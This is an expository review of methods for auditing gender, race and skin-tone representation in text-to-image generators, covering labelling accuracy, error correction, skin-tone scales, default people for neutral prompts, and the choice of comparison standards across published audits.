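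These labels can't measure how many generated people are trans or nonbinary. Adding a third category wouldn't help, because a nonbinary person can look like anyone, and a program that reported "3% nonbinary" would be judging by haircuts and clothes. An auditor could count people who visibly depart from gender norms, which Dong and Wang think might reveal some discrimination against them. An auditor could also name the group in the prompt and study how the generator draws it.

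A score has *construct validity* if it measures what it is named for. One test is whether the score uses the right features. Dong and Wang cite a study in which details such as background colours predicted gender even after the person had been removed from the picture. A program could use such clues to predict gender well without detecting how anyone looks. The low "bias" score for masked surgeons in an earlier example probably fails this test. Another test is whether the score agrees with established measures of the same thing. Dong and Wang also count the consequences of using a measure as part of its validity.

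### Human raters, face classifiers and vision-language models

Human raters are the natural reference because the labels are meant to record what viewers see, but raters disagree. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026), two raters' agreement on race was 0.786, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed much less on who looked Hispanic.

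Agreement between people and programs also depends on the category of stereotype. Dai and colleagues compared human ratings of stereotyping with those of two vision-language models and found a correlation of 0.84 for race, gender, profession and age. For the remaining categories, the correlation was only 0.51 with one model and 0.60 with the other.

A face classifier can only label faces that a detector has found. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports that two detectors missed many faces in portraits from a version of Stable Diffusion. If a detector misses dark-skinned faces more often than others, the audit will undercount dark-skinned people even if the classifier is accurate.

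FairFace, a widely used classifier, sorts faces into seven racial categories. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) gives its accuracy as 97% for gender, 90% for race and 73% for age. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tested it on 1,832 faces generated from prompts such as "a group of three Black women". FairFace's label matched the requested race 95.7% of the time and the requested gender 99.7% of the time. DeepFace, another classifier, matched the race 88% of the time and the gender 93% of the time.

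These figures may overstate how reliably faces can be classified in an audit of neutral prompts. A prompt for a Black woman may produce a face that is unusually easy to classify, while a prompt for "a doctor" can produce one that people are unsure how to classify.

Some audits barely check their labels. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) used DeepFace to label 8,100 pictures as showing a man or a woman, and one author reviewed 50 of them and agreed with 48. That result is consistent with an accuracy from about 86% to over 99%. The paper admits this weakness but argues that it can't explain the main result, that 76.4% of the pictures were labelled as men. That seems right, because if half of the people had looked like women, DeepFace would have had to mislabel more than half of those women. Labelling errors could more easily explain a smaller skew.

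When a vision-language model assigns the labels, the wording of the question matters. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026), which tests models on photographs, limits the gender answer to one word, "male" or "female", and the race answer to seven options. An auditor who reused the gender question would label every masked surgeon male or female. Girrbach and colleagues avoided this in their count of LAION by allowing the answer "unclear".

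### Correcting a count for wrong labels

Even a fairly accurate program can badly misjudge the share of a rare group. Suppose it recognises 90% of the women in a set of pictures (its *sensitivity*) and correctly labels 95% of the men as men (its *specificity*). It labels 12% of a generator's engineers as women. If the true share is *p*, the program should report

observed share = 0.90 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p).

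Solving for *p* gives

p = (observed share − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
= (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.85
≈ 0.082.

About 8% of the engineers are women, although the program labels 12% as women. In 1,000 pictures, there would be about 82 women and 918 men. The program would label 74 of the women correctly and 46 of the men as women, so more than a third of the 120 people it counts as women would be men.

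Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, tested this correction on hand-labelled generated faces. For one generator, 64.2% of the faces were labelled as women. A classifier with about 97% accuracy estimated 61.0%, which the correction raised to 63.8%. A classifier with 86% accuracy estimated only 53.2%, which the correction raised to 63.6%. Teo and colleagues point out that some published methods for making generators fairer reported improvements smaller than these measurement errors.

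The correction depends heavily on the error rates. If the specificity in the engineer example were 97%, the corrected figure would be about 10%, and if it were 90%, the figure would be 2.5%. Fifty pictures are too few to distinguish between these two specificities reliably. The error rates also have to be measured on pictures like the ones in the audit, since a program that works well on portraits may do worse on people in helmets.

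"True" in this calculation means what the human raters said. The correction brings a program's results closer to the raters' judgments, but it can't resolve disagreements among the raters or add a category they didn't use.

Dong and Wang also recommend adding up a program's probabilities instead of counting its final labels. If a program gives each of 100 doctors a 60% chance of looking like a man, counting the final labels gives 100 men, while adding up the probabilities gives 60. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, meaning that about 60% of such doctors look like men to human raters.

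### Clusters instead of labels

In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid labelling individual pictures. They combined 17 options for ethnicity, one of which left it unstated, with "man", "woman", "non-binary person" and "person" to make 68 prompts. They used these to generate 2,040 pictures with DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion, then converted the pictures to embeddings and grouped them by similarity into 24 clusters. They also generated pictures for 146 professions and recorded which cluster each picture fell into.

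One cluster took in 40.1% of the profession pictures. The identity pictures in it came mostly from prompts that said "man" or left gender open, often with "White" or "Caucasian". To compare the output with the US workforce, Luccioni and colleagues combined the clusters in which "woman" was a common prompt word, and did the same for "Black". They ranked the professions by the share of workers in each group and divided them into fifths:

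| Professions | Share of US workers | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle fifth by share of women | 47.1% women | 32.2% in "woman" clusters | 6.0% |
| Top fifth by share of women | 86.8% women | 83.0% | 56.3% |
| Middle fifth by share of Black workers | 10.5% Black | 7.3% in "Black" clusters | 3.4% |
| Top fifth by share of Black workers | 22.1% Black | 16.8% | 4.5% |

Grouping the clusters this way reintroduces labels. Some "woman" clusters also contain many pictures from prompts for nonbinary people, and a "Black" cluster contains pictures from prompts that said "Multiracial" or "Pacific Islander". The percentages therefore don't measure exactly how many people look like women or Black people, though DALL·E 2's figures are so low that the general conclusion probably holds. Dong and Wang think clustering avoids some of the problems of direct labels but doubt that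 anyone can avoid prediction completely.

The clusters also depend on how the generators draw each group. One small cluster contains mostly pictures from "non-binary" prompts. A profession picture assigned to that cluster resembles what these generators draw for "non-binary", which may itself be a stereotype.

Luccioni and colleagues also had a program write captions for the profession pictures without giving it a list of categories. Even so, almost 98% of the captions contained a gendered word such as "man" or "woman", and none contained "non-binary".

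### Scales for skin tone

Auditors can learn little from race labels about colourism, which is discrimination based on skin tone and can occur within a racial group. Some auditors therefore measure skin tone separately.

The Fitzpatrick scale has six types based on how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (2025) describes people with type I as always burning and people with type VI as never burning. Dermatologists first used a four-type version to plan light treatments, and the two darkest types came later. Critics say the scale still distinguishes light tones better than dark ones. Generated people have no reaction to ultraviolet light, so a rater who assigns them a Fitzpatrick type is judging colour, which the scale wasn't made to measure.

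The Monk scale, by the Harvard scholar Ellis Monk, has ten tones from light to dark, and raters pick the one that looks closest. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 1,515 photographs of 19 people in varied lighting and poses. Trained raters in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana gave each picture 25 ratings in total. The middle rating was within one point of Monk's own for all but one of the people. The test was fairly lenient because one point either way covers three of the ten tones.

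Raters in different countries also rated skin tone differently. In a smaller test, professional photographers in India tended to place one person between 3 and 5, while photographers in the United States placed the same person between 5 and 7. Schumann and colleagues recommend at least ten raters from five regions for difficult pictures, instead of the usual three.

### Measuring colour from pixels

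Auditors can also calculate skin colour directly. A program finds the pixels that show skin and converts them to CIELAB, a system designed to match how people perceive colour differences. It describes each colour by its lightness L* (0 to 100), its position between green and red (a*) and its position between blue and yellow (b*). A common summary is the *individual typology angle*:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π.

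A higher angle means lighter skin. *True to Tone?* (2026) lists the usual boundaries between six classes as 55°, 41°, 28°, 10° and −30°. *Fairness-Aware Grouping for Continuous Sensitive Variables* (2025) treats six groups based on this angle as the Fitzpatrick scale, though that scale classifies how skin reacts to the sun, which a colour measurement can't show.

The calculation is repeatable, but its result depends on the light in the picture as well as the skin. A face with L* = 65 and b* = 18 has an angle of about 40°, which puts it in the third-lightest class. Dimmer light that lowered L* to 55 would reduce the angle to about 16° and move the face to the fourth class. Brighter light that raised L* to 70 would increase the angle to 48° and move the face to the second class. *TrustSkin* (2025) warns that even a small change near a boundary can move a face into another group.

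This matters for audits because lighting can vary with the prompt. If a generator draws executives in bright offices and miners underground, the executives' skin will measure as lighter even if both groups have the same complexion. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reduces the effect of glare and deep shadow by using the dominant skin colours rather than a simple average, but this can't correct for dim light across a whole face. Trained people are better at judging skin tone in poor light. In the tests by Schumann and colleagues, the raters' median answer was on average 0.78 points from Monk's in both good and poor light.

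Measures of skin tone can disagree even under controlled lighting. For *A Lightweight Differentiable Method for Real-Time Skin Rendering and Digitization* (2026), researchers photographed 45 people under even light from the front and calculated their Monk tones. Some of the results differed from the tones the people had chosen for themselves.

Make-up causes a similar problem, because a program that measures skin tone from pixels will count foundation as skin. A generated person, unlike a photographed one, has no real skin colour under the make-up, so the auditor has to decide whether make-up counts as part of how the person looks. Adding "without makeup" to the prompt partly solves this, but it may also change whom the generator draws.

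### Does a richer family mean lighter skin?

Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026) used the Monk scale to test whether wording about income changes the skin tone of generated people. Their paper, *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, comes from the student workshop of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. To find a reliable labeller, they first had three vision-language models rate the photographs from Schumann and colleagues' set, with the Monk scale shown beside each one. Sixty people, recruited through posters with QR codes at a Munich university, each rated 108 of the photographs. The table compares these ratings with the set's official ones. The last column uses three broad groups (light, medium and dark).

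| Rater | Average error (points) | Correct broad group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.93 | 81% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 0.98 | 79% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.35 | 71% |
| Average of 60 people | 1.46 | 59% |

GPT-5 mini beat even the best individual, whose average error was 1.20 points. But the individuals were volunteers working alone, while the raters in the earlier study were trained and pooled their answers, so the result doesn't show that a model beats a well-run panel. GPT-4o mini gave no usable answer for about a quarter of the photographs, and its score excludes them.

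The researchers then chose 210 occupations and asked for a portrait of a person in each, "from a high income family" or "from a low income family", in the style of a government ID photo. A second version of each prompt added restrictions, including no make-up, a neutral expression and a plain background. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, GPT-5 Image mini and Grok 2 Image each made one picture per prompt, 2,520 in all. The paper reports 2,515 usable pictures, but the 15 exclusions it lists would leave 2,505. GPT-5 mini labelled the skin tones.

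All three generators drew darker people for low-income families:

| Generator | Average tone, high income | Average tone, low income | Difference | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2.88 | 4.42 | 1.54 | 1.57 |
| GPT-5 Image mini | 3.52 | 5.13 | 1.61 | 1.82 |
| Grok 2 Image | 4.26 | 5.06 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

The first two effects are very large. Overall, 96.4% of the high-income portraits fell in the lighter half of the scale, compared with 69.4% of the low-income ones. The income gap was a little smaller with the restricted prompts (for GPT-5 Image mini, for example, it was 1.52 points instead of 1.69), but each generator's reduction could be due to chance.

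Every job title appeared with both income levels, so the choice of jobs can't explain the difference in skin tone between them. This matters because some titles point to a region. "Boda boda driver", for example, is an East African term for a motorcycle taxi driver, and it would be no surprise if those drivers had dark skin.

The results for single occupations are much weaker. Maurya and colleagues report a gap of 1.89 points between the ten occupations shown with the lightest skin and the ten shown with the darkest, which include auto rickshaw drivers and shepherds. Each occupation has only about 12 pictures, so the averages are noisy, and I estimate that picking the extremes from 210 of them would produce a gap of roughly 1.2 points by chance alone. Some of the difference is probably real, but considerably less than 1.89 points.

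The pictures also followed gender stereotypes in many jobs. For instance, every software engineer and truck driver looked like a man, and every nurse and nanny looked like a woman. Some portraits, mostly from Grok and often for titles with the word "helper", appeared to show children at work. The researchers didn't count these.

The biggest remaining doubt about the income result is whether GPT-5 mini's skin tone labels are biased. Its average error of 0.93 points matters little if the errors are random, because they would largely cancel out over hundreds of pictures. But the model was given the whole portrait, including the clothes. If it tends to rate the same skin as darker on someone in a worn shirt than on someone in a suit, part of the gap comes from the labels rather than the generators. The researchers checked its ratings only on real photographs, not on the generated portraits. They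 could test for this bias by having it rate the same generated faces with the clothes and background cropped out.

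## Who appears when the prompt names no group

An image generator's *default people* are the ones it usually draws in response to a neutral prompt. An auditor can use labels to count them, but the result depends heavily on how the auditor words the prompts and summarises the counts.

### OpenAI's test of 4o image generation

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contains a detailed test of default people. It compares 4o image generation, a generator built into the GPT-4o model, with the older DALL·E 3. One set of prompts asked for individuals, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor", and another asked for groups, such as three construction workers. OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times, labelled the gender, race and skin tone of the people shown, and calculated three measures:

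- **Overall shares:** the percentage of people with each label.
- **Varied-output rate:** the percentage of prompts that produced at least two different labels in 20 pictures. OpenAI calls this the frequency of heterogeneous outputs.
- **Entropy:** how evenly the labels are spread, from 0 to 1. OpenAI calls this "skew", which is confusing because a higher value means a more even spread.

These are the main results for individuals:

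| Measure | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled male | 86% | 79% |
| Labelled White | 90% | 67% |
| Labelled Black | 0% | 19% |
| Labelled East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Entropy: gender | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Entropy: race | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Entropy: skin tone | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Varied-output rate: gender | 35% | 46% |
| Varied-output rate: race | 52% | 85% |
| Varied-output rate: skin tone | 61% | 96% |

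The newer generator drew a wider range of people on all three attributes, though gender changed least. Most of the increase in racial diversity came from a larger share of Black people. The East Asian share fell, both for individuals and for groups (from 13% to 4%), and neither generator drew a measurable share of Southeast Asian people or people with very dark skin. Entropy can't reveal a loss like this because it measures only how even the shares are, regardless of which group has which share.

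Groups were more balanced. Men made up 56% of the people in 4o's group pictures. Every group prompt produced both men and women, partly because a picture of three people has three chances to include a woman.

OpenAI doesn't state how many prompts it used or how often its labels were wrong, so readers can't calculate a margin of error. It also says the data doesn't imply a single correct balance. In a separate test, it checked for unwanted variety, such as changing the race of the American founding fathers.

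### How 79% men can give an entropy of 0.27

The overall shares and the entropy seem inconsistent. A 79/21 split has an entropy of 0.74 under the formula used earlier for sources, scaled to run from 0 to 1. OpenAI reports 0.27, which would match a split of about 95/5.

The likely explanation is that OpenAI calculated the entropy for each prompt separately and then took the average, though the addendum doesn't spell out the calculation. Suppose one prompt produces 20 men and another produces 20 women. The 40 pictures together have an entropy of 1, but each prompt has an entropy of 0, so the average is 0.

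The other figures fit this explanation. When each prompt contributes the same number of pictures, the average entropy per prompt can't be higher than the entropy of all the pictures pooled together, and all 12 entropies in the addendum (three attributes, two sets of prompts, two generators) are lower than the entropies of the corresponding overall shares. If each picture had a 79% chance of showing a man whatever the prompt, about 99% of prompts would show both genders within 20 pictures, but the varied-output rate was only 46%.

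An invented set of 100 prompts comes close to all three gender results for 4o. If 39 prompts produce only men, 15 produce only women and 46 produce about 86% men, then men make up 79% of the total, the average entropy is 0.27 and the varied-output rate is 46%. Other combinations would also work, but in all of them 54% of the real prompts produced the same gender 20 times out of 20, which is more striking than the 79%.

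The overall share measures how often men appear across the whole test, while the average entropy measures how much variety someone would see by repeating one prompt. A generator that drew only men for half of all jobs and only women for the other half would have an overall share of 50% and an average entropy of 0.

### What the varied-output rate misses

A prompt counts as varied if even one picture in 20 differs from the rest. For a generator that draws men with probability *p*, the chance of this is

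1 − p²⁰ − (1 − p)²⁰.

If a prompt produces a man 95% of the time, a set of 20 images has a 64% chance of including at least one that doesn't show a man, so the prompt will usually count as varied. A prompt can also be wrongly counted as uniform, because 20 men in a row is consistent with a true share as low as about 86%.

The rate also depends on the number of pictures:

| Share of men the generator draws | Varied in 5 pictures | Varied in 20 pictures | Varied in 100 pictures |
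|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 95% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 90% | 41% | 88% | nearly 100% |
| 79% | 69% | 99% | nearly 100% |

OpenAI notes that running each prompt more often "will yield better results". Generating more pictures does make the estimate for each prompt more precise, but it also raises the varied-output rate even when the generator hasn't changed. Rates from two audits can be compared only if both used the same number of pictures per prompt.

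Labelling errors also raise the rate. If a program mislabels 2% of men as women, a prompt that always produces men will still count as varied 33% of the time. Race labels are usually less accurate than gender labels, so this is a bigger concern for 4o's 85% rate on race. But even if all of DALL·E 3's 52% came from labelling errors, the same error rate couldn't produce 85% for 4o, so at least part of the increase is real.

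### Four ways to ask for a person

OpenAI mixed job titles with more general descriptions. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, a 2026 audit by Roberto Balestri, used only four general phrases, each followed by "photorealistic". Balestri made 400 pictures per phrase with each of two commercial generators, 3,200 in all, and labelled them with DeepFace. The table shows the percentage labelled as men.

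| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| All four | 70.6% | 6.3% |

The two generators have opposite defaults, so the pooled figure of 61.5% women represents neither. Balestri speculates that Google may have overcorrected for a male skew in its training data, while GPT Image 1.5 may follow its data more closely.

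GPT Image 1.5 also reverses its default when the prompt says "someone". With 400 pictures per phrase, chance moves each figure by 5 points at most, so the differences between phrases are real. But four phrases are a very small sample of the ways to ask for a person, so the overall share of men, 70.6%, is only a rough estimate for neutral prompts in general. It would be 85% without "someone" and 61% without "a human being".

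These results also show the averaging effect in real data. The pooled pictures from GPT Image 1.5 have a gender entropy of 0.87, but the average of the four separate entropies is 0.57.

DeepFace labelled 96.4% of all the people White. It labelled none of the 1,600 people drawn by Gemini Black or Asian. If these labels are right, each group probably makes up no more than 0.2% of the people Gemini draws by default. GPT Image 1.5 drew 38 people labelled Black and 6 labelled Asian. The people were also young, with an average estimated age of 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT Image 1.5.

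The skin tone measurements fit poorly with the race labels. Gemini's pictures for "a person" averaged 5.1 on the ten-point Monk scale, compared with 3.5 for GPT Image 1.5. Balestri notes that the women often wore blush and other warm make-up, which would affect the measurement. DeepFace may also have labelled some people White whom human viewers would place in another group. Having people label a sample of the pictures would help settle this. Until then, the gender result is more reliable than the 96.4% figure.

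### Why the results differ from OpenAI's

OpenAI labelled 67% of the individuals in 4o's images White, while the figure for GPT Image 1.5 in Balestri's audit is 97%. The gap may exist partly because GPT Image 1.5 is a different, later generator. The prompts may also contribute, since a job title may produce a wider range of people than "a person" does, and "photorealistic" may steer a generator towards the look of stock portraits. The race labels differ too, since OpenAI cites FairFace for its categories and Balestri used DeepFace.

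The access route could also matter. Balestri sent prompts to GPT Image 1.5 through Microsoft's Azure service for programmers, which may skip ChatGPT's prompt rewriting. OpenAI's test of DALL·E 3 involved a chat model, which sometimes did not call the image generator. To separate these explanations, an auditor would have to change one thing at a time, for example by sending the same prompts to the same generator through both routes.

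Published descriptions of DALL·E 3 differ on which gender it favours. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) says the people it generates by default are disproportionately White, young and female. Less than two years later, OpenAI reported that 86% were men. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (Hammad and Sowah, 2025), a small study, found, like the system card, that OpenAI's generator leaned towards women, and suggested that OpenAI's changes to the prompts might explain it.

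The earlier system card drew partly on a trial in which prompts were written by users, many of whom may have asked for women. After that trial, OpenAI also tuned ChatGPT to add more diverse descriptions of people. "DALL·E 3" therefore refers to a generator combined with rewriting instructions that changed over time. OpenAI warned in 2023 that ChatGPT and the API could give different results, so an audit should record the generator's name, the date, and whether the images came from ChatGPT or the API.

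### The effect of one adjective

*Beyond the Prompt* (Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues, 2025) varied an adjective in the prompt, whereas Balestri varied the noun. The researchers asked six open image generators for "a portrait of" someone in each of five hospital jobs, and put "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate", "neutral" or nothing before "portrait". They ran the generators on their own computers so that no hidden rewriting of the prompts could affect the results. They made 100 pictures for each combination of generator, job and wording, 15,000 in total, and labelled them by hand.

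FLUX.1-dev, one of the six, responded strongly to the wording. The table shows its percentage of men:

| Job | No adjective | "neutral" | "aesthetic" | "beautiful" | "corporate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist | 90 | 79 | 58 | 43 | 96 |
| Hospital director | 20 | 11 | 9 | 2 | 41 |
| Paramedic | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 37 |
| Surgeon | 17 | 17 | 7 | 5 | 67 |
| Nurse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An auditor would find that FLUX draws mostly male surgeons when the prompt asks for a "corporate" portrait, but mostly female surgeons when the prompt omits that adjective, so testing only one of these prompts would give a misleading result.

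Adding "beautiful" to a prompt with no adjective lowered the share of men in 18 of 24 combinations of job and generator and raised it in none. These counts exclude nurses.

Vandewiele and colleagues conclude that the word "corporate" favours men, but their counts clearly support this only for FLUX. Across the 24 combinations, "corporate" raised the share of men in seven, lowered it in ten and left it unchanged in seven. For hospital directors drawn by HiDream, another generator, "corporate" cut the share of men from 72% to 25%, and even "neutral" cut it to 46%.

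Some defaults hardly changed. All 3,000 nurses were women, regardless of the generator or adjective. Qwen-Image drew every surgeon and hospital director as a man in all five versions of the prompt. A test of prompt wording limited to those jobs would have found no effect.

The comparison between generators is less certain than the comparison between adjectives, because the generators ran at different guidance strengths, from 1 for FLUX and HiDream to 8 for Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). Stronger guidance can increase skew, so the ranking might change at other settings. But guidance can't fully explain the skew, since HiDream produced only male surgeons even at a strength of 1.

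Auditors can address this sensitivity by sampling the wording of prompts, as they do the starting noise. They would write many versions of each request and report both the average result and the spread. Generating more images from one fixed prompt only makes the estimate for that prompt more precise.

### Whether newer generators show a wider range of people

*Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) uses "bias" in a sense that has little to do with social groups. The researchers tested 103 generators released between August 2022 and December 2024. They asked each for pictures of 100 random objects, three times per object, and checked the images for things they had not requested.

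One of their measures compares the objects in the prompt with those in the picture:

mismatch = 1 − (objects in both) / (objects in either).

If the prompt asks for an apple on a table and the picture also contains a bowl and a window, two of the four objects match the prompt, so the mismatch is 0.5. The other measures show whether a few unrequested objects dominate the output and whether a classifier recognises the requested object.

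By these measures, general-purpose generators improved over time, while those adapted for art or anime got worse. The average mismatch fell from 0.56 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 0.49 for version 3.5 Large. But SDXL, released between those two, had a worse combined score than version 1.4. A generator may also score better because it stops adding bowls to pictures of apples, yet still draw every surgeon as a man.

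The hospital pictures are more relevant, and they show no general trend towards balance. SDXL, from 2023, drew 63% of its paramedics as men, averaged over the five wordings. The three generators released in 2025 (HiDream, Qwen-Image and HunyuanImage 2.1) drew between 93% and 100% as men. FLUX, from 2024, drew 9%. OpenAI's comparison found improvement, but it covers just two generators from one company.

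### What developers publish about default people

In its 2023 reporting, OpenAI mainly scored how well ChatGPT's rewritten prompts matched the behaviour it wanted, and described the scores as meaningful only relative to each other. The 2025 addendum gave actual shares of the people shown and named entropy and the varied-output rate as "key metrics" for measuring future progress on gender.

The system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 contain neither metric. In the April 2026 card for Images 2.0, OpenAI reports a test with 3,112 pictures from prompts designed to break its rules. A grading program judged that 685 of the pictures broke the rules, and the safety checks caught 658 of them. In the September 2026 card for Images 2.5, OpenAI breaks down a similar test by type of content. Of the prompts meant to produce hateful pictures, 0.36% led to a prohibited picture that the checks would have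 let through, the same rate as for Images 2.0.

These tests measure what happens when someone tries to get a prohibited picture. They don't cover the ordinary user who asks for a doctor, and a generator could pass them all while drawing only White men as doctors. OpenAI may still measure internally who appears by default, but the public can't tell from the two cards whether the 79% has gone up or down. A table with the number of people given each label for each prompt would let outsiders calculate all three of OpenAI's 2025 measures.

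Google's recent cards also give no figures on the gender, race or age of the people drawn. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) gives scores, based on human comparisons, for tasks such as editing pictures and drawing text, and lists hate speech among the content its policies aim to prevent. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (February 2026) compares the new generator's picture quality with that of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which drew 94% women in Balestri's audit.

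Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (June 2026) lists a diversity test, but it covers the "style diversity of non-natural images", not the people in them. Missing figures don't prove that nobody measured which people appear by default. According to Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, teams separate from the developers evaluated that generator, and their evaluations covered "representation".

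## Choosing a standard of comparison

About 5% of lawyers in the United States are Black, according to American Bar Association figures cited by Mucher and colleagues. If an image generator draws twenty pictures of "a lawyer" and one of them shows a Black person, it has matched the profession. It has also drawn fewer Black people than the US population would suggest, and far fewer than an equal split between groups would require. An auditor has to choose a standard before calculating any skew, and different standards give very different answers for the same prompt:

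| Standard | Black lawyers in twenty pictures |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for White, Black, Hispanic and Asian people | 5 |
| US population (roughly 13% Black) | 2 or 3 |
| US lawyers (about 5% Black) | 1 |
| Lawyers in an invented city where 30% are Black | 6 |
| Equal quality for every group | any number, if the generator draws them as well as the others |
| Following the request | any number |

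The first four answers are averages, so a small set of images can differ from them by chance. If 5% of lawyers are Black, a generator that matched the profession perfectly would still draw no Black lawyers in 36% of sets of twenty (0.95^20).

Mucher and colleagues open their paper with a schoolgirl who asks her school's AI platform for an image of a lawyer six times and gets a White man each time. She concludes that lawyers don't look like her. But a generator that matched the profession's racial makeup would still show her no Black lawyers in six images 74% of the time. If it showed four racial groups equally often, this would happen 18% of the time. Making the generator match the profession more accurately would therefore do little for this girl.

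### Equal shares

The case for equal shares is that anyone can become a lawyer, and most pictures of lawyers aren't statistical reports. A drawing on a classroom poster, for example, suggests who can become a lawyer. Google gives a similar reason in its technical report *Imagen 3* (2024), saying it aims for pictures that reflect "that anyone can be a doctor or a nurse".

Equal shares can also serve as the standard where statistics are missing or skewed. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) built a system that looks up demographic figures for a prompt and generates pictures to match. The target is instead equal shares of six skin types for "a smiling person", because no figures exist, and for "a person suspected of a crime", because arrest records partly reflect whom the police choose to stop.

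The main objection to equal shares as a standard is that they can misinform. If a quarter of the lawyers in a set of generated pictures are Black, someone who took the pictures as evidence would conclude that the same is true of American lawyers, and might doubt that Black people face barriers to entering the profession. Equal shares also fit some prompts very badly. Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, argue that an audit shouldn't penalise a generator for drawing no women when the prompt asks for an athlete at the 2022 FIFA World Cup, which was a men's tournament.

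What counts as equal also depends on the list of groups. With four groups, five of the twenty lawyers should be Black, but with the seven racial categories of the FairFace classifier, about three should be. Dividing the four groups further by two genders and four age bands gives 32 combinations, more than twenty pictures can include.

### Workforce and census figures

An auditor who compares output with official figures doesn't have to invent an ideal. The comparison also shows where a generator exaggerates real disparities, which is hard to defend under any standard. For example, a generator that draws no Black lawyers misrepresents the profession as it is now and gives a discouraging picture of its future.

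*Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) compares pictures from two generators with US labour figures for 2022. Three paid workers labelled each of the 50 pictures collected per occupation. Women's share of the pictures came within five percentage points of the US figure for only 8 of 43 occupations with DALL·E 2 and 7 of 43 with Stable Diffusion.

These results look a little worse than they are, because 50 pictures are too few to reliably show a match within five points. If women hold half the jobs in an occupation, a perfectly matched generator would land within five points only about 52% of the time. The chance is higher for more lopsided occupations, so a perfect generator would average fewer than 43 matches but at least 22, which is still far more than eight.

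The generators ranked the occupations by women's share in roughly the right order. The correlation between women's real share of each occupation and their share of the pictures was 0.84 for DALL·E 2 and 0.87 for Stable Diffusion. A generator can have a high correlation and still exaggerate every difference between occupations. DALL·E 2, for example, drew almost no women as chief executives.

The results for race were much worse. DALL·E 2 generated no Black people for 72% of the occupations. Even for a profession that was only 5% Black, a generator that matched the profession's racial makeup would leave Black people out of a set of 50 pictures just 8% of the time, so chance can't explain this.

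Naik and Nushi warn that matching the labour figures wouldn't make a generator fair, because the figures reflect discrimination. For example, if few lawyers are Black because earlier generations kept Black people out of law schools, a generator that draws one lawyer in twenty as Black accurately reproduces the result of that exclusion. Mucher and colleagues ask whether a generator should do that or show "an aspirational future", and leave the answer to whoever buys or builds it.

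The auditor also has to choose whether to compare the tool's output with the profession or with the population. Both figures are official, but one Black lawyer in twenty would match the profession, while two or three would match the population.

### The user's own locality

The American figure of 5% is wrong for a user in Lagos. Nearly all lawyers in Nigeria are Black, so nearly all twenty pictures should show Black people. A national standard can also be wrong within its own country, since the lawyers a child might meet in Atlanta differ from those in rural Vermont.

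Some auditors have begun to use figures from outside the United States. *BAFIS* (2026) audits five generators with prompts in several languages and compares the resulting 21,140 pictures with statistics from the German Federal Employment Agency. However, Germany's official statistics don't classify people by race, so a German auditor can look up the share of lawyers who are women but not the share who are Black.

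Matching local figures can also reproduce local exclusion. In a town where every lawyer is White, this standard requires twenty White lawyers, and a Black child there would learn the same lesson as the girl in the story. The standard is also hard to apply. The generator would need the user's location, and even that may not show who the picture is for, since a designer in Lagos may be working for a client in Oslo.

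### Equal quality for every group

An auditor can avoid deciding what share of images should show each group by testing whether the generator draws every group equally well. If one user requests "a Black lawyer" and another "a White lawyer", both should get a convincing picture of what they asked for. This standard is easy to defend because hardly anyone would argue that some users deserve worse pictures.

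Naik and Nushi compared pictures of men and women using a score that measures how far a set of generated pictures is from real photographs, with lower scores being better. DALL·E 2 scored 164 for "a portrait of a male announcer" and 237 for a female one. In general, pictures were closer to photographs when the prompt named the gender the generator already drew most often for that job. The researchers think a lack of variety explains much of the gap, since most of the female announcers looked East Asian.

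Some failures are plainer because the picture contradicts the prompt. At least 9% of DALL·E 2's pictures for "black mail carrier" showed White people. *INFELM* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an audit by a team at TikTok, tested nine generators with prompts that named a group. On average, the pictures contradicted the requested gender 3% of the time and the requested skin tone 67% of the time. The skin tone figure probably exaggerates the problem, because prompts such as "an Asian firefighter" name a race, while the checking program sorted pictures by skin tone.

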